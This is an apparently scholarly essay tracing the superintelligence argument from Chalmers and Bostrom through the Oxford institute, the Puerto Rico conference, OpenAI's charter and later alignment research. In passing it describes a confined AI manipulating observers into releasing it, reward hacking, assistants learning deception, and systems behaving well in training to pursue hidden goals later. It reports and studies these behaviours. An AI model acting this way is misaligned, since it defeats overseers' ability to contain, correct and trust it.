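One internal constraint would be to build a machine that answers questions but has no goals of its own. Chalmers considered this a useful first step at best, because someone would eventually build a machine with goals. Another would be to start from simulated or enhanced human brains, which would probably share most human values, and people at least understand the faults in those values.

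For any other kind of machine, the designers have to choose its values, and Chalmers described two ways this could go wrong. If they tell the machine to see that human values are fulfilled, it might change what people value to make the job easier. If they make it value the same things as people do, it might compete with them for those things. He also thought people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful machine that valued scientific progress, even if it was neutral about human existence rather than hostile.

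Chalmers also suggested making the first machines strongly averse to creating successors. Researchers could then study each generation before deciding whether to build the next. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted it was very far from foolproof. This approach would give people some of the time for trial and error that they would lose in a sudden explosion, but only if every leading project adopted it.

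How long a superintelligence would keep the values its makers chose depends partly on whether David Hume or Immanuel Kant was right about rationality. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could value anything. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and rationality grows with intelligence, a superintelligence might reject its makers' values as irrational, but the values it adopted instead might be better. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Relying on Kant is much riskier for designers than relying on Hume, because if Hume was right, a machine given bad values will not correct them by reasoning.

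The main external constraint Chalmers considered was keeping the machines in a simulated world until people had checked that they were safe. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because people learn nothing from a simulation they never observe. Vinge had already argued that a confined machine could persuade people to release it. Chalmers added that it might not need to talk to anyone. If it could read human texts, it could work out how people think, then act in ways that would lead anyone watching to release it. The makers would therefore also have to keep information about humans out of the simulation.

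Testing a machine in a simulated world is less useful if the machine has never heard of humans, because observers would have to guess how it would treat them from how it treated the other inhabitants of its world. Chalmers still thought a simulated world would be safer than a robot body for early systems. If the observers disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down while they worked on something else. He thought switching it off might be unacceptable, because that would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious.

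### The 2012 symposium

The journal invited commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers replied to 26 of them in 2012. By his rough count, four endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. About twelve focused on whether it would happen. Only three, by an economist and two AI researchers, focused on how to make it go well. None of the nine academic philosophers who contributed made this their main subject, although it was the part of the problem that most needed moral philosophy. Even Bostrom, writing with Shulman, concentrated on the evidence from evolution.

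The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking improvements would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defined each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so McDermott had to show that such steps would run out. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, and he admitted he had no decisive proof that the steps would not run out. But he thought that speed and numbers might be enough even if intelligence stopped growing. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

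Hanson compared the conflict between people and machines to the one between old and young. Older generations rely on law and contracts to protect them once younger people have more power, and he thought people could deal with machines in the same way. Chalmers replied that people might have little to offer such powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law. Whether they respected it would depend on their values, so designers would still need to get those values roughly right.

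Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building a more advanced one until people understood the risks. The delay would give philosophers more time. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence, so someone would build an ordinary machine more intelligent than the nanny before the nanny was ready.

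McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought other problems, such as environmental catastrophe and people's dependence on the internet, deserved the attention more. Chalmers replied that the world has enough people to think about several problems. He thought at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about a singularity if there was even a 1 per cent chance of one in the next century. He conceded that this might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could reach a reasoned judgement about that without a good deal of thinking first.

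This partly fills a gap in Good's argument for early discussion, which did not explain what the discussion would achieve. A hundred people cost little, and they can find out whether more work would help. But the argument supports a trial rather than a permanent programme. If they worked for twenty years and learned nothing designers could use, that would be a reason to stop.

Chalmers's 2010 paper made the subject more respectable. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations for it, along with an abstract crediting it with encouraging philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously. By spring 2026, Stanford University was offering a course in both computer science and philosophy on whether AI systems can be moral agents (Moore and Gottlieb 2026, *How to make a moral agent*). One of the course's lectures, Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment*, includes Yudkowsky's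 Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more readers than Chalmers's paper and influenced funders and AI companies. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic thought. In the book's last chapter, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom asked which of those ideas people should work on first.

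The chapter opens with a joke about the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. According to a colleague of Bostrom's, the medal shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage and defends it to his fellow mathematicians. Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier, so its value lies in having the information sooner. If someone else would soon have solved the problem, even a brilliant first solution may have done the world little good.

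Philosophers can apply this test to their own questions. Suppose a philosopher proves in 2030 that numbers exist independently of minds, and that a superintelligence would otherwise have proved it in 2060. People then learn the answer thirty years earlier, which may be valuable for its own sake, but waiting would have done no harm.

Now suppose the question is whether a machine built to benefit everyone should count animals as well as people, and that its makers will fix its goals in 2060. The makers can use an answer that philosophers reach in 2059, but by 2061 the machine may already be protecting a goal that leaves animals out. Those two years could matter far more than the thirty years gained on the question about numbers. Finishing in 2030 would be safer still, because others would have time to find mistakes and the makers would have time to accept the result.

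Bostrom suggested that philosophers leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors, and meanwhile work on making sure that there are such successors. Häggström also quotes a footnote in which Bostrom said he did not want everyone to abandon pure mathematics or philosophy, but hoped that some of the best minds would move to problems where an earlier answer makes a difference.

People can't always tell which questions can wait. In 2012 Chalmers suggested that superintelligent descendants might be people's best hope of solving the problem of consciousness. But he also worried about switching off a simulation, so people may need at least a partial answer before they run one. They could perhaps manage with a rule for when to treat a machine as conscious, and leave the full explanation until later. With other famous problems too, people may often need to solve only a small part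 early.

Häggström found a paradox in Bostrom's way of measuring value. Two groups of mathematicians once announced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. If nobody else would have proved it for ten years, the two proofs together brought the result forward by ten years, but neither proof brought it forward at all on its own, because the other group had one too. The paradox matters less to someone deciding whether to begin, because they don't know which groups will succeed. If two independent groups each have a 50 per cent chance, adding the second raises the chance of a solution from 50 to 75 per cent, which could easily be worthwhile for a problem with a deadline.

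A reader of the post objected, more practically, that people rarely know when they will need a result. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old, later helped Google rank web pages. The reader thought that a delay of fifty years in finding the theorem would have made no difference, but that a delay of two hundred years would have. Häggström agreed that such judgements are extremely hard, but replied that researchers have to choose their problems under uncertainty anyway. His reply is stronger for the philosophy of superintelligence than for most pure mathematics, because people can at least say which decisions the makers of a superintelligence will face.

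### Specifying a process instead of the values

The makers may face those decisions before a superintelligence exists. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog post on the book, describes the "control problem" as a problem for the engineers who build a superintelligence's precursor. Bostrom called such a precursor a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.

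Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote happiness. To write a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, the programmer has to define happiness precisely enough for a computer. Philosophers cannot agree on a definition even in ordinary words. The programmer would have the same trouble with justice or freedom, and might also have chosen the wrong value.

Bostrom's alternative was "indirect normativity", in which a machine's makers specify a process for finding the right values instead of the values themselves. He proposed it to address the problem that "we may not know what we truly want". *Indirect normativity*, a short reference article, gives the example of defining a machine's values as those a rational agent would hold under idealised conditions.

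Indirect normativity is a more developed form of the delegation Good suggested in 1982, which left people to decide whether to trust the machine's answer and act on it. Indirect normativity makes both finding the answer and acting on it part of the machine's goal. If its makers have specified that goal correctly, the machine has no reason to give them a convenient falsehood. But they have to write the specification without the machine's help, which leaves them with several philosophical problems to solve.

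The makers of a superintelligence must first choose a process for determining its values. Coherent Extrapolated Volition would have the machine act on what humanity would want under better conditions. Bostrom also considered telling it to work out what is morally right and do that. If morality turned out to require maximizing pleasure, such a machine might replace humanity with something that could feel more of it. As a compromise, the machine could act on humanity's wishes as long as they were morally permissible. Bostrom also imagined using nearly all the galaxies to produce pleasure and keeping one for humans and their descendants.

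In a reading group on the book, KatjaGrace (2015) asked in *Superintelligence 24* when a laboratory should choose each of these options and when it should carry out only the extrapolated wishes of its own members. She thought the chapter said too little about what people should do if there is an objective morality and they don't care about it. People can't leave this question for the machine to answer, because they already answer it when they choose the process. Dividing the galaxies among different moral views doesn't avoid the question either. A reader in the group pointed out that people who give suffering overriding weight will object to others' noble struggle in whatever galaxy it takes place.

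Bostrom also thought the makers would have to decide how the machine makes choices under uncertainty, what it assumes before it has any evidence, and whether people should review its plans before it acts. Its starting assumptions could do permanent damage. If a machine that reasons by Bayes's rule assigns zero probability to fish feeling pain, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. If it started at one in a million, evidence could raise the probability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought people could leave at least decision theory to a machine of human ability, which would leave the makers with fewer decisions.

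Häggström doubted whether human values would be consistent with one another even after a machine had worked them out. People want something to strive for, so any life they find meaningful must lack something. Providing that thing would make the life better, since otherwise the thing would not have been worth striving for. The same is true of the next thing they lack, and repeating this step could lead to a world in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes supplying constant pleasure, which almost nobody wants. He was not sure how serious this problem was. One could avoid it by denying that getting what one strives for always improves a life on balance, but then the machine would have to determine when to stop helping, and people disagree about that too.

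### Critics of the urgency

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then became chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu's research arm, thought the work was premature. In an interview reprinted in *Superintelligence 29*, a post from the same reading group, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. To show how far AI had to go, he said translation systems had processed more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people.

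Ng's doubt about productive work did not depend on his example, which was about the systems of the time. A reader of *Superintelligence 29* found the doubt reasonable, especially for technical work, but thought the comparison with Mars misleading. Overpopulation on Mars would be obvious well before it became a disaster, but the moment when technical work on AI safety became possible might be hard to notice and might come too late. The reader suggested that researchers who thought the work premature should name a test result or expert forecast that would make them start. Ng's objection also applies less to philosophical questions, such as whether animals should count, because people can discuss them without knowing how anyone will build the machine.

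Another reader of Bostrom's book wanted to slow science down until philosophy caught up, because the book's hardest questions were about value. Bostrom instead wanted philosophers to choose their questions according to how much time was left before superintelligence arrived.

Bostrom's recommendations went beyond philosophy. According to *Superintelligence 29*, he gave priority to analysing the strategic situation and to building a group of capable people who took the future seriously. He especially wanted to find "crucial considerations", ideas that could show that a seemingly helpful plan was harmful. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, he was frustrated by two common reactions to the book. Some people called him alarmist because they thought superintelligence was impossible, and others thought his advice was futile because nobody could control a superintelligence. He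 pointed out that both views lead people to do nothing while there may still be time to solve the problem.

### What Bostrom has said since

Four years after the book, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn still called superintelligence a "speculative prospect" in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They worked out what would be unusual about a world facing it and which considerations governments should therefore give extra weight.

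In a more recent paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom returned to the trade-off between speed and care. The title of Mindplex's report on the paper, *Bostrom on AI development*, includes the phrase "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth", meaning to reach the harbour quickly and then moor slowly. In 2003 he had similarly advised building superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible.

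The new analysis mainly considers people who already exist, and they will die if nothing changes. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If only existing people count, a year's delay must cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. According to Mindplex, giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes an even earlier date seem best.

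Bostrom did not propose this as a policy, and Mindplex reports his warning that a pause could drive development underground, encourage countries to cheat on agreements, or become a permanent ban that deprived people of the benefits. The analysis leaves out the value of future generations. If they count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of people now alive, and a year of preparation could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by much less than 0.75 points.

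## How the claim entered AI safety research

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially for three years, with money from the donor James Martin. This gave him the chance to hire the kind of people he had asked for in 1997. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he wanted people who could work without an established method, preferably polymaths. One of the first hires was Anders Sandberg, who had taken part in the 1998 debate about Vinge and, like Bostrom, belonged to the Extropians.

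The institute is the best-documented link between the early texts and AI safety research. Records of hiring, citations and grants are better evidence of influence than similar ideas are. Many people have noticed that a machine may do what its makers said and not what they meant, and most did not get the idea from Wiener or Good.

### The Oxford institute

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, partly because the European Union was paying for that work. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. Sandberg adds that members had discussed the danger from AI for many years, citing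 Bostrom's 1997 essay in a footnote. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, the AI company he had recently co-founded, and Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among attendees. The institute then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers. In 2013 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another of its conferences. These events exposed people who built AI systems to Bostrom's argument, but they are not evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

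The evidence is better for some researchers. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike credited Yudkowsky and, above all, Bostrom with bringing long-term worries about AI into the mainstream media. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Leike at an AI safety discussion at the institute in January 2018. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies.

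Many AI researchers doubted that the subject contained any real science. Partly in response, the institute's staff began to publish at AI conferences. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme at the institute on how governments and companies should manage AI, which became an independent centre in 2021. The institute grew to about 40 staff, but in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

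### The 2012 histories and a grant-maker

Luke Muehlhauser collected many of the early texts in his 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, while he was running the Singularity Institute. Wei Dai, a reader, doubted that this was a good use of Muehlhauser's time. Muehlhauser replied that history could help people estimate how often others reach such conclusions independently. The timeline begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would come to dominate humanity and wanted people to destroy them all.

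The timeline is less reliable as a record of influence. For example, Muehlhauser refers readers to Bostrom's 1997 essay in a note on Good's 1970 request for an association. The two requests are similar, but the note is not evidence that Bostrom had read Good's.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, kept a copy of the timeline, dated 31 May 2016, on its website. Muehlhauser had moved to the organisation by then. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, whose Holden Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012. The copy does not show whether the timeline affected any grant.

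Muehlhauser (2016) examined old forecasts of human-level AI to help Open Philanthropy investigate the risks. He wanted to know whether earlier failures were a reason to distrust new predictions. Muehlhauser presented Good as a forecaster who kept changing his date. By 1970, Good had moved it from 1978 to about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser thought people often exaggerate how confident the field's founders were, and that most AI researchers had become cautious by the mid-1970s. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three published between 1971 and 1992.

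He also found that 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection came from one close group of futurists, many of whom had talked to each other on the Extropians list and SL4. He took this as one more reason not to draw strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The argument reached a much larger group of AI researchers at a 2015 conference in San Juan, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three DeepMind founders on the organising committee. One session covered whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely, and whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in that session, and Vinge and Yudkowsky were on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg.

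Moral philosophy had a smaller part. The session on law and ethics mainly covered self-driving cars, legal liability, and military and financial systems. No session was devoted to what a superintelligence should value, and the listed speakers included no theologians.

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories, including DeepMind's founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. By the end of the year the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures.

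The letter was based on a research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They justified early work much as Good had, arguing that a non-negligible chance of success in AI is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They cited Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 essay when discussing a narrower problem, how to verify a machine that repeatedly changes itself. Before switching on its successor, such a machine might try to prove that the successor will behave well. But Gödel's theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from establishing in the obvious way that a similar system can be trusted, and nobody knew how to overcome this obstacle.

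The agenda's references do not include Good's 1970 request or de Garis's call to moral philosophers. The early argument therefore entered the agenda mainly as a source of technical problems, although Russell and his colleagues did say the work also needed philosophers and lawyers.

Within days, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers thought safety mattered and that he agreed with them. He had already praised Bostrom's book, so the letter may have persuaded him that there were respectable people to fund rather than that the danger was real. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that 37 research teams were to share about $7 million.

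### What the laboratories' founders wrote

Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who both attended the conference, helped to found OpenAI that December. Its opening announcement said that human-level AI could do immense good or immense damage, and that nobody could predict when it would come within reach. It cited none of the early authors, but Sam Altman, another founder, had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in February as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

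In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Vinge had feared a similar arms race in 1998. But the charter does not mention him, and OpenAI's founders could easily have seen the danger themselves, since they were entering a competitive industry.

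### What engineers found for themselves

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) attributes AI safety research to two motives, the old worry about a singularity and the more recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. The 2015 agenda supports this account. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) oversimplifies by tracing the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

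Russell and colleagues drew on decades of work on proving that software meets its specification. They quoted Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who wrote in 1994 that society would reject autonomous software agents unless people had a credible way to make them safe. They also gave a textbook example of a fault that people can discover without knowing about superintelligence. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can get a higher score by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

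One of the agenda's suggested methods for giving machines human values also came from ordinary AI research. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone acting and infers goals that would explain their behaviour. Russell proposed the method in 1998 and developed it in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In 2008–09 a panel of the main American AI society was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on how to understand and verify complex systems. Engineers had confirmed for themselves that goals are hard to specify, which was an important premise of the early argument. Their experience did not support the argument's claim that there was a deadline for getting goals right, because the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner with a bad goal can switch it off and try again.

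### From ultimate values to training

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the two lines of work together. They mentioned the fear of superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, but thought researchers could study accidents more precisely without such extreme cases. They divided the subject into five problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

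- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because going round would take longer.
- Reward hacking: it covers its camera so that it sees no mess.
- Scalable supervision: it must learn from a few human judgements because people cannot check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket to see what happens.
- Distributional shift: it uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

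Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later helped to found Anthropic. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems that researchers could test on existing machines, but none was about what an ideal machine would value. The paper assumes that the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean room and an unbroken vase, and discusses how to get the robot to provide them.

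The growth of machine learning made this approach more natural. Bostrom had imagined a programmer trying to write down a definition of happiness. Modern developers instead train a system on examples and feedback, so they have to ask what the feedback teaches it. Burden and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. In a failure of "outer alignment", developers reward the wrong thing. For example, if people reward an assistant whenever its answers seem helpful, it may learn to deceive them, because deception earns the same reward. In a failure of "inner alignment", developers reward the right thing, but the system acquires another goal and behaves well in training only because that helps it pursue the other goal later.

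Yudkowsky's example of an AI that values smiles anticipated both problems. That AI seemed successful while it was weak. The later work is more useful to developers because it identifies where they can intervene. They can change the reward, give human judges better help, or test whether the system behaves differently when given signs that it is unmonitored.

Researchers also questioned the assumption that one machine would suddenly overtake everyone. Christiano argued that a powerful technology usually follows a slightly worse version of itself. If progress is gradual, weaker systems may misbehave first and give people a chance to correct the design. Ben Garfinkel, then at the Oxford institute, added that even if most possible designs are dangerous, people won't necessarily build one of those. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers choose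 the arrangement with all of them shut. Burden and colleagues accept this point but warn that a system's ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if its other abilities do not, so the early warnings could stop just when people needed them.

The original fear became less visible in technical work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed AI as an existential risk at length. The fear has since returned in more mathematical form. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Bostrom alongside recent work on reward hacking. Most known examples of reward hacking have been harmless, but the paper attributes the danger to a machine's extraordinary competence. It concludes that if a machine's objective concerns only outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting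 the machine's abilities.

### Deadlines in grant-making

Timing remained important to research funders. A grant-maker who expects superintelligence in ten years has reason to fund people who can produce results quickly, while one who expects it in fifty can pay for students and new university departments. In a second study for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Muehlhauser therefore tried to establish what was known about when advanced AI would arrive. He focused on what machines would be able to do because he thought this was easier to predict than how they would do it.

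He later became more doubtful about how much past forecasts can teach. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for the track record of predictions made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much, partly because the predictions were often too vague to check.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless had to act on some view of the future. It gave the Oxford institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, which Sandberg says came from the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had received up to then. The faculty's limits on hiring left much of the second grant unspent. In the post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critic claims that the organisation was badly mistaken about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely disaster was, and that these beliefs controlled its funding. The critic asked readers to prove this wrong, so the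 post is better evidence that people were still arguing about AI timelines than that the funders had made a mistake.

### Value lock-in

Philosophers continued to discuss the older question about permanent values under the name "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, perhaps for ever. William MacAskill, who wrote about lock-in in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, had written a report on technological risks with Bostrom in 2014. MacAskill and Toby Ord, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, also helped start effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Sandberg says the movement and the institute influenced each other.

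Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that general AI would make lock-in technically possible. Human institutions change over time because their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but a digital mind could keep exact copies of its values and use those copies to correct errors.

This answers part of de Garis's argument that an artilect's morals would not last. In the earlier illustration, a moral code with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each redesign almost never lasted through 5,000. Suppose the artilect keeps three copies, compares them after every redesign and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. It loses the code only if at least two copies go wrong in the same redesign, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of the code lasting through 5,000 redesigns rises to about 98.5 per cent. The calculation assumes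 that the copies fail independently and that the artilect wants to repair them, and it applies equally to a bad code.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse applied the concern to the near future in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, such as how to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, who may claim resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have.

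According to Bostrom's track hypothesis, the future depends mostly on the values present when superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky thought it depends mostly on the first goals of a self-improving machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people could lose their influence over different parts of the future at different times, in some cases before any machine was superintelligent. Making AI obedient would not prevent these losses. For example, a general could use obedient AI to make himself dictator, which would take away everyone else's power to choose even though engineers had solved the technical problem.

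They also gave a new reason to doubt Good's idea of leaving the philosophy to a machine. They agreed that people could leave many questions to later AI systems, but not those that must be answered before the systems are good enough to help. Philosophers can use this distinction to choose their work. They can postpone finding the correct theory of the good if a machine will be able to help with it in time, but not deciding who should control that machine.

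### Philosophers inside the laboratories

Some laboratories now employ philosophers, although their jobs differ from the one Bostrom described in 1997. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, works at Anthropic on the character of its AI system, Claude, including how it should behave when honesty conflicts with kindness or a user asks about a disputed moral question. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025 to work on related questions. In an earlier report, which Burden and colleagues considered the most complete assessment of the danger from misaligned AI, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent.

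Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, has studied whose values AI should follow. In a 2020 paper, he argued that because people disagree deeply about morality, developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had wanted a superintelligence to work out what people would agree on under better conditions, whereas Gabriel asked what people could accept as they are.

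Philosophers in these jobs can see their conclusions used within months, which Good and de Garis could not have expected. But they work for companies with a commercial interest in releasing the system. A philosopher at Anthropic can help decide what Claude should value, but is less well placed to persuade the company that nobody should build its successor. Whether to build more advanced systems at all was de Garis's main question for moral philosophers, and answering it probably requires people whose salaries do not depend on the answer.

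### The dispute over the field's origins

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, gave a much more critical history in a 2024 paper. They grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements inspired the race to build general AI and inherited ideas from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They cited the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society, as one link to eugenics.

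Gebru and Torres argue that people in these movements imagine a utopia of enhanced or digital people, and treat both building general AI and making it safe as steps towards it. They say the movements neglect the harm that AI companies already do to workers and to people whom the systems treat unfairly. They also object that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, because engineers need to know what a system is for before they can say whether it is safe. They want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead.

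James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it lumped together groups with different politics, including left-wing transhumanists who want everyone to have access to new technology. The groups also have many members in common but far fewer shared opinions. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the Extropians list but disagreed about almost everything relevant to an intelligence explosion.

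The documents support part of the critical history. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were all active among the Extropians, and the institute, the 2015 conference and several large grants connect them to present research. But the history fits other parts of the field poorly. Wiener reached his warning through control engineering, and the work on verifying software and on inverse reinforcement learning has no evident connection to transhumanism. Personal connections also do not establish shared aims. Huxley's belief in eugenics, for example, does not show what a later transhumanist thought about it.

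Whether a superintelligence would protect a bad goal depends on how such machines work, so even a complete history of the claim would not settle it. But that history affects how much people should trust agreement among those who make the claim. Suppose ten experts predict superintelligence by a certain date, and each is twice as likely to do so if the prediction is true as if it is false. If they reached their views independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the prediction is true by 1,024. The odds only double if nine of them copied the first. Muehlhauser's 18 forecasts from one circle of futurists are therefore much weaker evidence than 18 independent judgements would be.

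Origins also matter to the parts of the argument about value. Someone who hopes to live forever as a digital mind may count the loss of that future as a catastrophe and be willing to take great risks for it, while someone without that hope may want the machine delayed for a century or never built. Neither is mistaken about how machines work, but if most of the people who define a "good outcome" hope to live forever as digital minds, they can easily mistake that hope for what humanity wants.

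## Whether work done before the systems exist is useful

Someone could accept every premise about superintelligence and still think people should prepare for it later, when they know more. Toby Ord gave reasons both for starting early and for waiting in a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk.

### What is better done early

Ord's main reason for waiting is that people are bad at foreseeing distant dangers. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that new laws would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She could not have known this at the start, but waiting would have reduced the risk of wasting her effort.

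Some kinds of work are more useful when done early. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it finds out. Someone who trains early has more years to use the training. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord also considered research that has to happen in stages, as a skyscraper has to be built one storey at a time. Extra people can't speed up such work much, so it has to begin sooner. The early authors' case depends heavily on this reason, because they assumed that the philosophy would take years however many people worked on it. Ord was less certain of it than of his other reasons, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead.

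Experts surveyed at the time gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which was then 25 to 35 years away. Ord thought research on a specific danger might be less than a tenth as valuable then as it would be later, while work that built up the field or improved its direction might be ten times as valuable. He called both figures plausible but had not measured either.

By this standard, Good's proposed association and Bostrom's call for a new discipline were better suited to their time than a detailed plan for a machine's goals. An association can revise its views when it learns what kind of machine people are building, while a detailed plan may become useless.

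Ord allowed for some early research on specific dangers, since people need it to find out whether a danger is real and to persuade other academics to take it seriously. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave him another reason. Suppose superintelligence might come in 10 years, after 20 people have worked on the problem, or in 40 years, after 2,000 have. One more researcher adds 5 per cent to the effort if superintelligence comes in 10 years, but only 0.05 per cent if it comes in 40. People who start now should therefore give extra weight to the possibility that it will come soon.

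### Whether the present is the most influential time

William MacAskill raised a broader doubt in 2019, when he asked whether now is the most influential time in history. He meant the time when someone who cares about the distant future does the most good by spending money and effort immediately instead of saving them for later.

If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries, a century chosen at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. Evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear if this century is the most influential than if it isn't raises the chance to only about 1 per cent. MacAskill thought the arguments about AI were not strong enough to overcome such a low starting probability. He also pointed out that people have become better at understanding how to affect the future, so their descendants may use the same resources more wisely.

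One reply is that very few centuries can contain the first superintelligence, and ours seems a better candidate than most. Another is that the case for early work requires only that some chances will disappear before later people can take them, not that this century be the most influential. If a machine's values become permanent in 2060, money saved until 2100 cannot change them. By 2025, when MacAskill wrote about the intelligence explosion with Fin Moorhouse, he was urging people to prepare for decisions of this kind.

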